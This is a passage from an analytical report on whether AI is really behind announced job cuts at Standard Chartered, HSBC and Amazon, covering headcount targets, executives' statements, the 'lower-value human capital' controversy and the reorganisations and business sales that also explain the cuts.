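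In the question session transcribed by Standard Chartered (2026), Winters said the programme was "not about cost cutting, although that will be the result". When a Bank of America analyst asked about the bank's investment in AI, he replied that the bank had not calculated a separate figure. He said such a figure would be "almost meaningless" because almost every process and productivity programme now had some AI in it. That may be a fair description of the bank's accounts, but it means outsiders cannot compare what AI costs with what it saves, or tell whether a job was cut because of AI or because the bank closed an old computer system.

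Costello's and Winters's explanations are compatible, since a bank can cut jobs because it is inefficient and use AI to do so. But if the software does less than expected, a bank that is cutting because it costs more to run than its rivals will look for other ways to reach 15%, while one that is cutting because AI can do the work will have to wait. Standard Chartered set a figure and a date for cutting staff but not for how much work AI must take over, which suggests that it is more firmly committed to the cut than to using AI to make it.

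Standard Chartered has also long saved money in other ways. Kapilashrami said that during her time there the bank had gone from eight regions to four and then to three, removing layers of regional management. Its Fit for Growth programme, which has more than 300 projects, is due to finish at the end of 2026, save $1.3 billion and cost about the same. The programme paid for some of the early work on AI, but also for simplifying processes and reducing the number of computer systems. The bank says it has kept spending on corporate functions flat since 2023 while its income grew strongly.

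### The work it wants to automate

Kapilashrami and Noelle Eder, the head of technology and operations, gave most of the detail in a joint session. The bank has mapped all its processes and the skills each one requires. Managers can then decide which activities to automate, which people should do with help from software, and which people should do without it. Commonwealth Bank splits its jobs into tasks in much the same way.

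The bank plans to have AI process routine payments and pass unusual ones to an employee, with the information needed for a decision. The number of staff will then depend on how many payments are unusual. According to Eder, AI is also helping the bank's programmers write software faster and with fewer defects, and helping its treasury manage available cash. The bank has given Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to a large part of its workforce.

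The most concrete example is in human resources. In Singapore and India, where the bank does more than half its hiring, AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) now guide new recruits through the joining process. The agents assign tasks, collect data and handle exceptions across several computer systems, and a person makes the final decision. Kapilashrami said this had reduced hiring managers' effort by 35%, and that the bank was using the results to work out how large its HR operations should be.

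That 35% does not translate directly into a number of HR jobs, because hiring managers work all over the bank, and an hour saved by the head of a trading team does not remove an hour of work from human resources. To work out how many HR staff it needs, the bank would have to know how much time the agents save those staff, and she did not give that figure. HR will also have fewer recruits to process if the bank replaces fewer of the people who leave, whether or not it uses AI.

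Several of the best results had little to do with AI. The bank replaced the 18 manual approvals it used to require for releasing new software with an automated sequence of checks. It combined more than 100 applications used by operations staff into 30 standard workflows on one screen. Manual queries about clients' payments fell by 28%. Kapilashrami and Eder presented all of this as the foundation for the bank's use of AI. Eder said that each full-time employee in operations now handled 30% more work than a couple of years earlier. With that gain, the bank could do the same amount of work with 23% fewer people, a larger cut than the one it plans for its support staff as a whole. It apparently used much of the gain to handle more business instead of cutting jobs.

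Eder said that generative AI often "doesn't come out of the box behaving itself", so the bank makes small changes and keeps adjusting the models. She also said that the bank's AI projects were split about equally between those for operational efficiency and those for revenue and clients' experience. About half are therefore not primarily meant to save labour.

Kapilashrami expected AI to affect every job at the bank and eliminate many of the activities within those jobs, but thought "very few jobs" would disappear completely. If so, AI will seldom replace a particular employee, but the bank may still need fewer people for the remaining work.

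### Attrition and redeployment

Katherine Lei, an analyst at J.P. Morgan, noted that some American technology companies were cutting 20% of their workforces and asked how a bank should handle this. Kapilashrami answered that "people's jobs are going to be impacted" and promised help with retraining for jobs at the bank or elsewhere. She did not say how many people the bank expected to make redundant.

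Standard Chartered may not need to dismiss many people to reach its target of cutting support staff by 15%. If 3% of its 51,000 support staff left voluntarily each year and the bank replaced none of them, the number would fall by 11.5%, or about 5,900 people, in four years and by 14.1%, or about 7,200, in five. The bank would reach 15% without any redundancies if 4% left each year for four years, or 3.2% for five. If 8% left each year, it could replace half of them and still reach the target in four years.

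These rates are invented, and in practice people do not necessarily leave the posts the bank wants to remove. A payments team with too many staff may lose nobody in a year when the cybersecurity team loses ten people it needs. The bank must then retrain the payments staff, dismiss them or miss its target. Kapilashrami said that in the previous year the bank had filled more than half its new jobs with existing staff through retraining and redeployment, up from less than 30% a year and a half earlier. This is good evidence that the bank can move people, but the figure is a share of new jobs, so it does not show what proportion of the people who lost their old jobs found another one.

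Costello promised to improve efficiency without more large restructuring charges, which companies report separately from their ordinary costs. Redundancy payments would then count against the bank's cost target. This gave the bank a further reason to prefer attrition, because it pays no redundancy money to staff who resign.

### What has happened since May

By December 2026, the published figures showed little sign of the cut. The August staff total was just over 81,000, compared with 80,000 from Li in May and 82,000 from GMT8 Press. These figures are too rounded, and their coverage too uncertain, to show whether staff numbers rose or fell. Even an exact total would not show whether client-facing staff were replacing support staff. In the first half of the year, most of which preceded the announcement, the bank spent $80 million on redundancies, up from $62 million a year earlier, while its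 overall staff costs rose by about 9% to $4.8 billion.

On 29 July 2026, Standard Chartered raised its forecast for 2026 income growth from the bottom of the 5 to 7% range to the middle, and said it expected expenses of about $13.3 billion, according to its *Q2 2026 results transcript* (2026). In his prepared remarks, Winters repeated the May targets but left out the reduction in support staff and the rise in income per employee.

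Two weeks later Kapilashrami said the bank's headcount in India was "only going to grow". Business Standard's *Standard Chartered expects India tech hub roles to grow as AI expands* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that about 22,000 people work in the bank's Indian capability centres, which do technology and support work for the whole group. Kapilashrami expected AI to lead to a "rebalancing" of staff around the world, with the Indian centres taking on more sophisticated work.

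Growth in India would make the cut much deeper elsewhere. If the bank counts all 22,000 staff in India as support staff and their number stays the same, the 7,650 posts would have to come from the other 29,000, a cut of 26%. 凤凰网's *AI抢饭碗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, lists the centres in Chennai, Bengaluru, Kuala Lumpur and Warsaw among those that the cuts will affect most. This and Kapilashrami's forecast could both be right if the Indian centres lose routine jobs and gain a larger number of skilled ones, but the people who lose the routine jobs would not necessarily get the new ones.

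At Commonwealth Bank, offshoring probably explained more of the Australian job losses than AI did. It cannot explain a 15% cut at Standard Chartered in the same way, because the target is global. If the bank closes a support post in Singapore and opens one in Bengaluru, it saves money but its headcount in corporate functions stays the same. To cut that headcount, it has to do the work with fewer people, stop doing some of it or give it to an outside supplier. Concentrating the work may still make automation easier. Kapilashrami said 43% of the bank's headcount was already in capability centres, and that having so many people and processes in one place allowed it to standardise the work and then apply AI to it.

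Winters spoke about the subject again on 3 November, at a summit of financial leaders in Hong Kong. He said the bank had about 100,000 staff, the same as when he joined 11 years earlier, and had since removed about 25,000 roles through automation and replaced them with others. *渣打银行CEO温特斯谈AI冲击就业* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the same numbers and reports that he said the bank created new roles at the same time. The headline of the 凤凰网 article described the 25,000 roles as 25,000 people whom the bank had quietly replaced with others. Winters did not say how many of the people in those roles had stayed, but he said the bank could attract new staff if some left despite the training on offer.

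He meant the figure to calm people who fear AI, and it does show that a bank can automate a lot of work without shrinking its workforce. The bank lost 25,000 roles in 11 years, or about 2,300 a year, which is faster than the roughly 1,900 a year needed to remove 7,650 support posts in four years. Older kinds of software must have done much of this, since ChatGPT appeared only in the eighth of the 11 years. The bank made up for those losses with new roles, but in May it promised investors that its support staff would shrink even after counting any new support roles. Its past therefore gives support staff very little reassurance, even if it gives some about the total number of jobs at the bank.

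In May, a week after Standard Chartered announced its plan, Reuters wrote that the bank was among the companies where AI was replacing some jobs. Reuters had good reason to include the bank, because Winters had named AI as a cause. But "were being replaced" described a four-year plan as something already under way, and "by AI" was too narrow, because Winters had also named automation and the bank's own examples include ordinary software and simpler procedures. It would have been more accurate to write that Standard Chartered planned to employ fewer support staff and expected automation, including AI, to take over part of their work. The bank's year-end headcounts will show whether it carries out the cut. To show how much of the cut was due to AI, the bank would also have to publish which work the software had taken over and how many people used to do it.

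## The dispute over Bill Winters's words about staff

On 19 May 2026, the day Standard Chartered announced its plan to employ fewer support staff, Bill Winters spoke of replacing "lower-value human capital". Over the next three days he sent staff a memo, posted twice on LinkedIn and apologised, while regulators in Hong Kong and Singapore asked the bank what he had meant. He did not change the plan. Much of the dispute was about whether the phrase was rude, but it was also about what was replacing the staff, because the example behind his remark was a new computer system, which he described without mentioning AI.

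### The remark and the Hong Kong project

The remark first appeared in a Bloomberg report by Choudhury and Wong, *StanChart CEO says AI to replace ‘lower-value human capital’*. Winters said the bank's programme was "not cost cutting" but "replacing in some cases lower-value human capital" with the bank's own financial and investment capital. But he told investors the same day that the programme would lower costs.

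Three days later Winters published what he called a verbatim transcript of the passage, which the Singapore news site Mothership reprinted in *StanChart CEO says sorry for ‘lower-value human capital’ phrase* (2026). He had been describing the replacement in Hong Kong of the bank's core banking system, the central software that keeps customers' accounts and records their transactions. He said such a replacement happens once in 40 years and is a disaster when it goes wrong. The programme took two and a half years, and the bank relied on people to help get the new system right even though the programme would affect their own jobs.

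Winters said those people knew what was coming and that the bank began retraining them as early as it could. It had reason to keep them because its markets were growing fast and skilled staff were scarce. Anyone who wanted to stay could retrain for another position, and anyone who felt they had "done my bit" could take a severance package once the migration was complete. He then said the sentence about human capital, and added that staff almost always got "good clear notice".

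In the passage, Winters spoke more kindly of staff than the headlines suggested, and he did not use the word "AI". Burleigh (2026), in *After receiving backlash, the CEO of Standard Chartered apologizes for hurt*, inserted "[AI]" at the start of the quotation, which made Winters appear to say that AI was replacing lower-value people. In the transcript, "it" seems to mean the migration, or the bank's general way of handling such projects.

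However, the transcript begins with "For example" and leaves out what the example illustrated. It also omits another remark that Choudhury and Wong reported from the briefing, in which Winters said the bank had "job role reductions in favour of the machines" and that these would "accelerate as we go forward into AI". Tom's Hardware quoted him as calling AI "a huge facilitator and enabler" of the bank's continuing work to automate its core systems. He was evidently using the Hong Kong project to explain what AI would later do on a larger scale. Bloomberg was therefore right to connect the disputed remark with AI, even though Fortune's insertion changed the sentence.

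Winters also told the briefing that the bank did not have job losses. That is hard to reconcile with the severance packages, unless he was counting only people who left against their will.

### The first objections and the memo

Halimah Yacob, a former president of Singapore, called the remarks disturbing and demeaning in a Facebook post the same day, according to The Online Citizen's *Halimah Yacob slams StanChart CEO over “lower-value human capital” remarks* (2026). "Workers are human beings with families, not just a form of capital," she wrote. She argued that people losing their jobs already faced an uncertain search for work, and that such a description made their situation worse. She also asked how the description would affect the morale of those who stayed.

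Halimah accepted that AI had made the workers redundant. She wanted companies to carry out such cuts humanely, but did not ask the bank to drop its plan. Other critics quoted by The Online Citizen objected to the decision itself. M Yazid, a creative director, said the bank's leaders had chosen to cut the jobs and should not blame AI. The columnist Chairul Fahmy pointed out that the bank was not in financial trouble and was pursuing higher returns for shareholders. The bank's income in the first quarter of 2026 had risen 9% to a record $5.9 billion, and its Hong Kong shares rose 2.5% on the day of the announcement, according to 凤凰网.

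Yazid had a point. Software can let a bank do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same people, and managers choose which. Standard Chartered had apparently used much of its earlier gain in operations to handle more business, but in May it chose to promise investors a smaller support staff.

The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, objected to the term "human capital". It cited *Accounting for Slavery*, in which the historian Caitlin Rosenthal describes how planters and merchants came to regard people as interchangeable commodities. Economists use the term in a milder sense, to mean the skills and knowledge that make people productive. Winters may have meant that some skills are worth less to the bank than they used to be. That is a statement about the market for employees' skills rather than their worth as people, though few employees would find it reassuring.

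On 20 May Winters sent staff a memo saying that his remarks had been taken "out of context", according to Alliance News' *Standard Chartered CEO Winters says AI comments taken "out of context"* (2026). Banking Dive, an American trade publication that saw the memo, quoted him as writing that the loss of roles reflects "changes in the work, not the value of our people". He expected some roles to shrink in number, others to change and new ones to appear. He said the bank would keep investing in retraining and redeployment "wherever we can".

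The memo did not calm everyone. Simon Peter Leung, a risk and compliance executive in Singapore who used to work for the bank, wrote on LinkedIn the next day that nobody should treat people as "disposable inputs". He warned that Winters's phrase would damage trust inside the bank and its reputation among job seekers. Banking Dive cautioned that a former employee may not be an objective judge. There was also discontent among senior managers and among staff in India and other large centres, according to Wilson and Choudhury, *StanChart CEO apologises for ‘lower-value human’ comments*. Their sources were anonymous, so it is difficult to tell how widespread the discontent was.

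### Questions from regulators

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, discussed the comment with Standard Chartered on 20 May. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises Hong Kong's banks, asked for an explanation too. Both wanted to know how the cuts would affect jobs in their markets, according to Reuters' *Regulators question StanChart following CEO Winters' AI comments amid job cuts* (2026), which relied on a Bloomberg report citing people familiar with the matter. The Hong Kong regulator also asked whether the bank was using AI as a pretext to cut staff.

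This was a reasonable question because the bank's interim finance chief had stressed its inefficiency when explaining the savings, while Winters had stressed AI. A pretext could also matter to a supervisor because a bank will make more mistakes if it dismisses the people who check payments before software can do their work.

Standard Chartered told Banking Dive by email that "talent is core to our strategy" and that it was investing to create new roles and to retrain and redeploy people "in line with regulatory expectations". The statement does not address whether AI was the real reason for the cuts, although the bank may have given the regulators a fuller answer in private. Fintech News Singapore reported that the bank also did not say how many jobs would go in Singapore.

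### Two rival bank chiefs

Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, who called Winters a friend, described the wording as "inartful" and told Bloomberg he would have spoken of "old jobs". His forecast was similar to Winters's. He expected AI to reduce JPMorgan's workforce "down the road", and said a bank with fewer back-office jobs would need more people dealing with clients. But he said society had to think about what to do if the change came too fast, according to Banking Dive.

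C.S. Venkatakrishnan, the chief executive of Barclays, disagreed more fundamentally. He told Bloomberg that "a job is much more than a collection of tasks" and compared his own productivity gain from AI with the arrival of internet search. On this view, a bank should use AI to make particular tasks more productive and be slow to conclude that it no longer needs the person doing them.

Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts of its own in October, about 5% of its staff worldwide. About 60% of the cuts were in support functions. 凤凰网 reported that the bank's finance chief said AI was making staff more efficient. Venkatakrishnan's gentler language in May was a poor guide to what Barclays would do. His argument may still be right, because a bank can value the parts of a job that software cannot do and still decide it needs fewer people to do them.

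### The two posts of 22 May

Winters first defended himself in a LinkedIn post on 22 May. He said the bank had for years retrained people whose jobs were at risk from automation. "In that context", he wrote, he had said that "lower-value roles are more vulnerable to automation" and that the bank had a responsibility to help people move into higher-value ones. He confirmed the planned cut and promised to keep speaking honestly about technology.

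One LinkedIn user replied to this post that "'Taken out of context' is the oldest deflection in the book" and called talk of new skills an insult to people's intelligence when the bank was cutting 15% of its workforce. The user overstated the cut, since the 15% applies only to support staff. Burleigh reported that another user disliked the phrase but appreciated Winters's openness, and said every organisation would eventually have to have this conversation.

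A few hours later Winters posted again. He acknowledged that his "choice of words" had upset some colleagues and wrote, "For that I am sorry." He attached the transcript, which he said made clear that he valued all of them.

The transcript supports part of Winters's defence, because it shows that he had talked about retraining and early notice before anyone complained. But the word "roles" does not appear in it, so his first post revised what he had said. The full passage gives a different impression of the bank as an employer, but the disputed sentence still describes replacing human capital with money and technology. He apologised for the upset but "stopped short of retracting the comments", according to Reuters' *StanChart CEO apologises for 'upset caused' by AI comments* (2026).

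UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, had said by 23 May that Winters's apology was not enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bill Winters ‘Lower-Value Human’ Apology Not Enough for Unions* (2026). Its head of finance, Angelo Di Cristo, said Winters should remember that he was talking about "thousands of people and families, not human capital". He promised to help local unions seek a fair deal, according to Hoodline's *Standard Chartered CEO in Hot Water Over 'Lower-Value Human' Gaffe* (2026).

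Singapore's Banking and Financial Services Union represents staff at Standard Chartered's Singapore unit. Its executive secretary, Catherine Cho, asked for training and support to begin early, and urged employers to consider retraining and redeployment first when technology changes a job. Fintech News Singapore reported that the union arranged for the bank's staff to get career guidance, training support and access to job fairs through two outside bodies.

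### Whether the bank was replacing work or people

Winters drew a real distinction between a role and the person in it. If software takes over a clerk's work and the clerk moves to a job in fraud prevention, the bank has kept the person, who may be better off. Early warning makes this more likely because retraining takes time, and the bank had two and a half years in the Hong Kong project.

His critics could reply that the bank set its target in headcount. It promised investors fewer people in support jobs, and that number falls by one whether a clerk transfers to a branch, resigns or takes severance. The phrase "human capital" was offensive partly because it described this way of counting quite accurately. Calling the clerk's job a "lower-value role" is more polite but does not make another job available.

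A difference between the Hong Kong project and the plan for 2030 also weakens Winters's argument. In Hong Kong, the bank knew which system it was replacing, roughly when the work would end and who was doing it, so it could warn those people. In May, it told more than 50,000 support staff what percentage of posts would go and by when, but not which ones. Someone in a payments team can't retrain for the end of a job without knowing it will end. The bank could still give each team good notice as it chooses what to automate.

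In the transcript, Winters did not say how many Hong Kong staff retrained or how many took the package. Without those numbers, it is unclear how many people the bank replaced along with their work.

### Promises to staff after May

The bank's language became warmer after the dispute, but it gave no public guarantee. Winters had described retraining, early notice and severance packages before anyone objected. The memo promised retraining and redeployment only "wherever we can", which leaves the bank to decide when they are possible. After the apology, a spokesperson told Burleigh that helping people whose jobs automation may displace was "what a responsible employer should do", and spoke of skilled, long-term employment inside or outside the bank. None of these statements sets a minimum number of retraining places or rules out compulsory redundancies.

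Standard Chartered says on its careers page *AI and careers* that more than 50,000 employees have completed over 25,000 tailored AI training courses. The page is undated, so the figure is not evidence that the bank was responding to the dispute. It is also hard to interpret, because 25,000 is too low a count of completed courses for 50,000 people and implausibly high as a count of different courses. In any case, training people to use AI in their current jobs is different from preparing them for other jobs when theirs end.

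In an interview with the Singapore broadcaster CNA on 9 October, *Standard Chartered CEO calls for AI guardrails* (2026), Winters called for limits on AI and said human judgement remained key to jobs. His May memo had listed judgement among the qualities the bank depended on. This emphasis on judgement was closer to Altman's argument about the "human part" of work than to Winters's own remark about human capital, but neither point commits the bank to keeping or retraining anyone.

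In November, Winters spoke about automation at a summit hosted by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the regulator that had asked in May whether AI was a pretext for job cuts. He acknowledged that people were afraid and said the right retraining could ease their fear, IT之家 reported. Standard Chartered's target for support staff had not changed.

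## HSBC: a forecast about jobs and the cuts around it

On 20 May 2026, the day after Bill Winters's remark about human capital, HSBC's chief executive, Georges Elhedery, told investors in Hong Kong that generative AI "will destroy certain jobs and will create new jobs". He gave no number or date. HSBC was already shrinking, mainly through a reorganisation that Elhedery had begun in 2024 to remove duplicated management and sell businesses. In October the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the bank planned to cut up to 70% of its British financial advisers and make more use of AI. That report was the clearest link so far between AI and particular jobs at HSBC.

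### What Elhedery said

The forecast was a small part of a long talk about making the bank "simple and agile", which HSBC published in its *Asia Seminar for Investors and Analysts* (2026). Elhedery said his first mission was to win over all 200,000 employees. He was concerned with how to give them the training and tools to become more productive, and how to keep them from "fighting us" or feeling anxious and overwhelmed. He said the problem was not how many of them would be left "at the end of the journey". The bank would provide the tools, he said, and it was "on them" as employees to use them.

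Elhedery allowed that HSBC's own staff of 200,000 might end up smaller, which matters more than his forecast that AI will destroy some jobs. Any banker could have made that forecast, and The Star's *HSBC says AI will destroy and create new jobs* (2026), a Reuters story, presents it as being about the financial industry in general. Elhedery did not say that HSBC had decided to cut any jobs because of AI.

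Elhedery had sounded more reassuring in an interview with a Bloomberg journalist that HSBC (2026) published in April. He said that "we as humans will not be replaced by AI", but that people who did not use it ran "a real risk that they will be displaced". The bank had given 170,000 employees AI tools for reading and writing documents and emails. Elhedery said he would monitor how much employees used the tools, and that using them was "not optional".

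His advice may help an individual employee keep a job, but it can't protect everyone, because the bank may need fewer people even if every employee uses the software well.

*HSBC chief urges staff to embrace AI as tech upends banking jobs* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in China Daily, called Elhedery's tone "measured" compared with Winters's. Standard Chartered had also given investors a target for reducing its support staff, while Elhedery had not linked any target to AI.

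Reuters wrote on 26 May that HSBC was among the companies where AI was replacing some jobs. This presented Elhedery's forecast as something already happening, though Reuters had reported it in the future tense five days earlier.

### The report of 20,000 job cuts

Reuters may have been referring to an earlier Bloomberg report, from 19 March, that HSBC was considering cuts that could affect about 20,000 roles in the coming years. It said Elhedery was betting on AI to shrink the bank's middle and back offices, which check, process and record transactions. Staff in the bank's global service centres who do not deal with clients were among those likely to be most affected, according to China Daily's version of the report, *HSBC ‘mulls deep job cuts from multiyear AI-fueled overhaul’* (2026).

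The story relied on people who asked not to be named because the discussions were preliminary. When Bloomberg repeated the figure of 20,000 in July, it attributed it to "a person familiar with the deliberations" (Taipei Times, *HSBC announces plan to hire 100 AI specialists*, 2026), so the figure may have come from a single source. HSBC declined to comment, according to Retail Banker International.

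The Standard's *HSBC weighs deep job cuts as AI overhaul unfolds Bloomberg News reports* gives the bank's staff at the end of 2025 as 208,720 full-time equivalents, a measure that counts two half-time employees as one. The 20,000 roles would be 9.6% of that. But the unnamed sources did not attribute all of them to AI, and Retail Banker International noted that some could come from selling or leaving businesses.

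Finance chief Pam Kaur had spoken about AI and costs only in general terms, telling a Morgan Stanley conference that the bank saw "opportunities to use AI both to cut costs" and to make employees more productive, according to MPA's *HSBC’s AI gamble puts 20,000 banking jobs on the line*. The magazine also reported that the cuts would take three to five years.

### The reorganisation since 2024

HSBC named Elhedery as its next chief executive in July 2024, and observers called him a "safe choice". He soon began a far-reaching restructuring (Chandler, 2026, *Georges Elhedery on HSBC's big bets on the Gulf and Asia*), which included dismantling the bank's matrix structure. In a matrix, employees typically answer to one manager for their country and another for their line of business.

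Elhedery reorganized HSBC into four businesses. Two serve its home markets, Hong Kong and the UK; one serves companies and institutions worldwide; and one serves wealthier individuals elsewhere. He cut the group's operating committee from 18 members to 12 and removed about 300 managing directors, or 15% of the total. He told investors that these posts had been duplicates under the old structure and that losing them had not affected the business.

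HSBC originally promised to save $1.5 billion a year, equal to about 8% of its payroll, by the end of 2026. Its *Interim Report* (2026) shows that by the end of June the bank had taken steps that would save $1.7 billion a year, and had raised the target to about $2 billion. These savings appear in the accounts later, because staff work out their notice and contracts take time to end. The accounts show savings of $0.6 billion in 2025 and $0.5 billion in the first half of 2026.

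Elhedery said the savings in the 2025 accounts were equivalent to about 4,400 full-time employees. That is roughly $136,000 each. If $1.5 billion is 8% of the payroll, the whole payroll is about $19 billion, or $90,000 per employee. The jobs HSBC cut therefore probably paid much more than average, which fits a programme aimed at managers. Some of the savings may not have been wages, which would narrow the gap. Either way, HSBC does not seem to have mainly targeted the service-centre clerks whom Bloomberg's sources had described.

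HSBC also keeps AI separate from this programme when describing the changes. On its second-quarter results call with analysts (HSBC, 2026), Elhedery listed five parts of the reorganisation. The $2 billion of savings was the third, and AI came under the fifth, a multi-year overhaul of about 50 processes and procedures. At a conference in June, he attributed the bank's cost cuts to simplifying, removing duplicates and closing or selling weak businesses. Generative AI was "accelerating" the redesign of processes, according to HSBC's *Goldman Sachs European Financials Conference* (2026).

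Elhedery had described that work more fully in May. In 2020, he said, he would have sent in dozens of process engineers to spend weeks reviewing each procedure and more weeks designing a new one. AI now speeds up the redesign, and some of the new procedures also use AI. One is the check on a corporate client's identity and business before the bank opens an account. Elhedery said productivity there had risen by 55% and the time needed to take on a client had halved. He also said AI had reduced false positives in the search for financial crime, which are alerts about innocent transactions, by 70%, and that investigations took half as long.

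With a 55% rise in productivity, the bank could check the same number of clients with 35% fewer people, or more clients with the same team. Elhedery did not say which it had done. These systems were in use by May, so AI may well have reduced the need for some staff before Reuters wrote its sentence, although HSBC had not announced any such reduction.

### How many people have left

HSBC's staff fell by 2,559 in the first half of 2026 and by 5,143 over the eighteen months to June, according to 星島頭條's *滙控香港年半大減逾千人手 英國減幅更達10%* (2026), a report on a Hong Kong news site. Combined with the total for the end of 2025, these numbers give the following picture:

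| Date | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Change since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about 211,300 | |
| End of 2025 | 208,720 | −2,584 (1.2%) |
| End of June 2026 | about 206,160 | −2,559 (1.2%) |

HSBC's headcount thus fell by 2.4% over eighteen months. The bank lost almost as many people in the first half of 2026 as in the whole of 2025. In 2025 the total fell by far less than the 4,400 posts that Elhedery said the reorganisation had removed, so the bank must have added at least 1,800 people elsewhere. It says it will use the latest increase in savings to help its businesses grow. Its operating expenses rose by 2% in the first half of 2026 despite the cuts, partly because it spent more on technology. Its profit before tax rose by 23% to $19.5 billion.

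HSBC's Hong Kong workforce fell by more than 1,000 over the eighteen months, with over 900 of those jobs going in 2025. Its UK workforce fell by 10%, apparently over the same period. HRreview's *HSBC weighs 20,000 job cuts as AI push puts thousands of* puts the UK workforce at roughly 34,700, so a 10% fall would be about 3,500 to 3,900 people. The two home markets would then account for around nine-tenths of the worldwide fall. This does not match the March report, which said the service centres would be cut most. It fits better with cuts to management and head-office posts, though some service centres may have shrunk while others grew.

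HSBC's headcount fell partly because it sold businesses. Employees who go with a sold business are no longer counted in HSBC's headcount, but they may keep their jobs under the new owner. In the first half of 2026 the bank completed the sale of its British life insurer, its South African business and its retail bank in Sri Lanka, and finished closing its retail bank in Bangladesh. The headcount totals do not separate employees who left through sales from those who resigned or took redundancy, so it is not possible to tell from them how many of the 5,143 left through sales. The sale of the insurer must account for some of the fall in British headcount.

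More such reductions are coming. HSBC has announced 15 exits from businesses or countries since the start of 2025. The sales of its retail bank in Indonesia and its business in Malta were among those still incomplete at the end of June. It has since announced that it will leave retail banking in Australia and Egypt and sell its insurer in Singapore. In January it also bought out the other shareholders of Hang Seng Bank, a large Hong Kong bank, and it expects savings from running the two banks more closely together. AI will therefore have caused only part, or none, of the fall in HSBC's headcount between now and 2028.

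This also makes the figure of 20,000 less dramatic than it looked in March. Spread over three to five years, it would be between 4,000 and 6,700 people a year. HSBC has lost about 3,400 a year since the start of 2025, and at its 2026 pace it would lose about 5,100. It could come close to 20,000 by continuing as it is, and newspapers could still describe those losses as the AI cuts that Bloomberg had reported.

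### The plan for British wealth management

The October report concerned HSBC's UK wealth business, which manages savings and investments for well-off customers. Norman's *HSBC set to axe UK wealth jobs as AI takes hold* (2026) reports that the bank was consulting on changes that could remove half of the management and specialist roles and up to 70% of the financial advisers. ПРАЙМ's *HSBC планирует масштабные сокращения в своем подразделении, пишут СМИ* (2026), a Russian agency's summary of the Financial Times story, attributes these proportions to people familiar with the plan, one of whom called the cuts deep, extensive and brutal. Affected employees were due to leave at the end of October.

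HSBC confirmed much less. It said its British business would keep developing and would offer wealth customers more digital products and services as their needs changed, according to *滙豐英國財管業務據報裁員、波及所有部門 財務顧問裁減7成人手 以AI服務高端客* in the Hong Kong newspaper 香港商報. The statement, as the paper gives it, contains no job numbers and does not mention AI. The bank also does not disclose how many people work in the unit, so outsiders cannot convert the reported 70% cut into a number of advisers. It is thought to have hundreds of relationship managers across the country. Even 1,000 job cuts would be less than 0.5% of HSBC's worldwide staff.

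The stated purpose, according to the Financial Times, was to use AI to serve wealthy clients better. A bank's adviser typically asks about a client's income, savings and plans, judges how much risk the client can bear, recommends investments, and reviews them later. HSBC said in a July statement, *Our strategy built on trust accelerated with AI*, that it had given relationship managers an AI tool that supplies current market information and personalised investment strategies. Such a tool does part of the preparation, while a person still talks to the client. In May, Elhedery had said that once the tools had "proven their worth" with employees, the bank could give them to customers.

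The size of the proposed cut suggests that the bank would need that further step, or would have to give some clients less advice. If 70% of the advisers go and the number of clients stays the same, each remaining adviser would have to look after 3.3 times as many clients. The 55% gain HSBC reported in checking corporate clients would justify cutting about a third of a team, and those checks are more routine than advising someone on a pension. HSBC's survey *The Trust Threshold* found that half of investors wanted AI and human advisers to work together. Some of them would use AI to find options and then ask an adviser to confirm the choice, so they would still need an adviser, but for less time.

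The cuts have other possible explanations. The unit's head, José Carvalho, had left in September, and the bank may have been changing its strategy as well as its software. Two years earlier it had hired heavily in British wealth management and private banking, aiming to double its assets under management there to £100 billion by the end of 2030. By the end of 2025 they had reached a little over £62 billion. This growth makes a simple retreat from the market less likely, but HSBC may have hired more advisers than the growth could pay for.

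A month after the report, Racquel Oden, the bank's head of wealth management in the United States, told a conference that AI would not take over the important work advisers do (Rogers, 2026, *AI revolution in full swing, but it won’t replace advisors*). Oden does not run the British business, but her view of advisers is hard to reconcile with the British plan unless HSBC expects AI to do different things in the two countries.

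### What HSBC is spending and hiring for AI

HSBC had been preparing to use AI in wealth management before October. In June it signed an agreement with Google Cloud that it said would let AI carry out 200 more tasks. The first uses included what the bank called "hyper-personalised" wealth management and the detection of financial crime, according to Norman (2026), in *HSBC targets $100m in savings with Google Cloud AI tie-up*. This makes it less likely that the bank thought of AI only when it needed a reason for the British cuts, although neither of Norman's articles connects the agreement to the cuts.

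The bank expects the most valuable projects under the agreement to make or save at least $100 million. That is 5% of the savings it plans from the reorganisation and about 0.3% of its yearly operating expenses. The figure includes new income, so only part of it would come from lower costs, and only part of that from wages. Even if the whole $100 million came from wages, it would cover only about 1,100 employees at the bank's average cost. The agreement alone could not support cuts on the scale Bloomberg reported in March, but it is only one of HSBC's AI projects.

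In July HSBC said it would hire at least 100 AI specialists for a new centre in Singapore. They will start with digital payments and software agents for treasury work (managing a company's cash). These are the new jobs Elhedery promised in May, but there is only one for every 51 jobs the bank lost in the eighteen months to June. Because they are specialist jobs in Singapore, a financial adviser in Leeds, for example, is unlikely to get one.

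By December, "replaced by AI" described HSBC better than it had in May, but only for the British advisers, and only if the unnamed sources were right about the plan and its purpose. Most of the fall in headcount that HSBC had reported by then came before that plan, and the bank attributed it to simpler management and the sale of businesses. Even for the advisers, the phrase is right only if an AI tool now does most of what they did. If the remaining advisers have each taken on more clients instead, or the clients no longer get personal advice, HSBC has mainly reduced the service.

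## Amazon: about 30,000 office jobs and changing explanations

Amazon announced cuts of about 14,000 office jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026, far more than any of the three banks. Four months before the first cut, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that AI would shrink the company's office workforce. When Amazon announced that cut, he told investors that AI was not really the reason. Amazon later cited management layers and team structure, while Jassy continued to predict that large companies would need fewer people for traditional jobs.

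### Jassy's memo of June 2025

Jassy sent the memo on 17 June 2025, and Amazon published it on its website the same day. Most of it was about products, but it also listed uses of generative AI inside the company, such as demand forecasting, stock placement and a rebuilt customer service chatbot. Amazon had built or was building more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications, which Jassy called a small fraction of what it would eventually build.

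Towards the end he wrote that Amazon would need fewer people for some current jobs and more for others. He said it was hard to know the net effect, but he expected AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" in the next few years.

Jassy gave no number, but he predicted that Amazon would have fewer office staff overall in a few years. This was a more definite claim than HSBC's Georges Elhedery made a year later.

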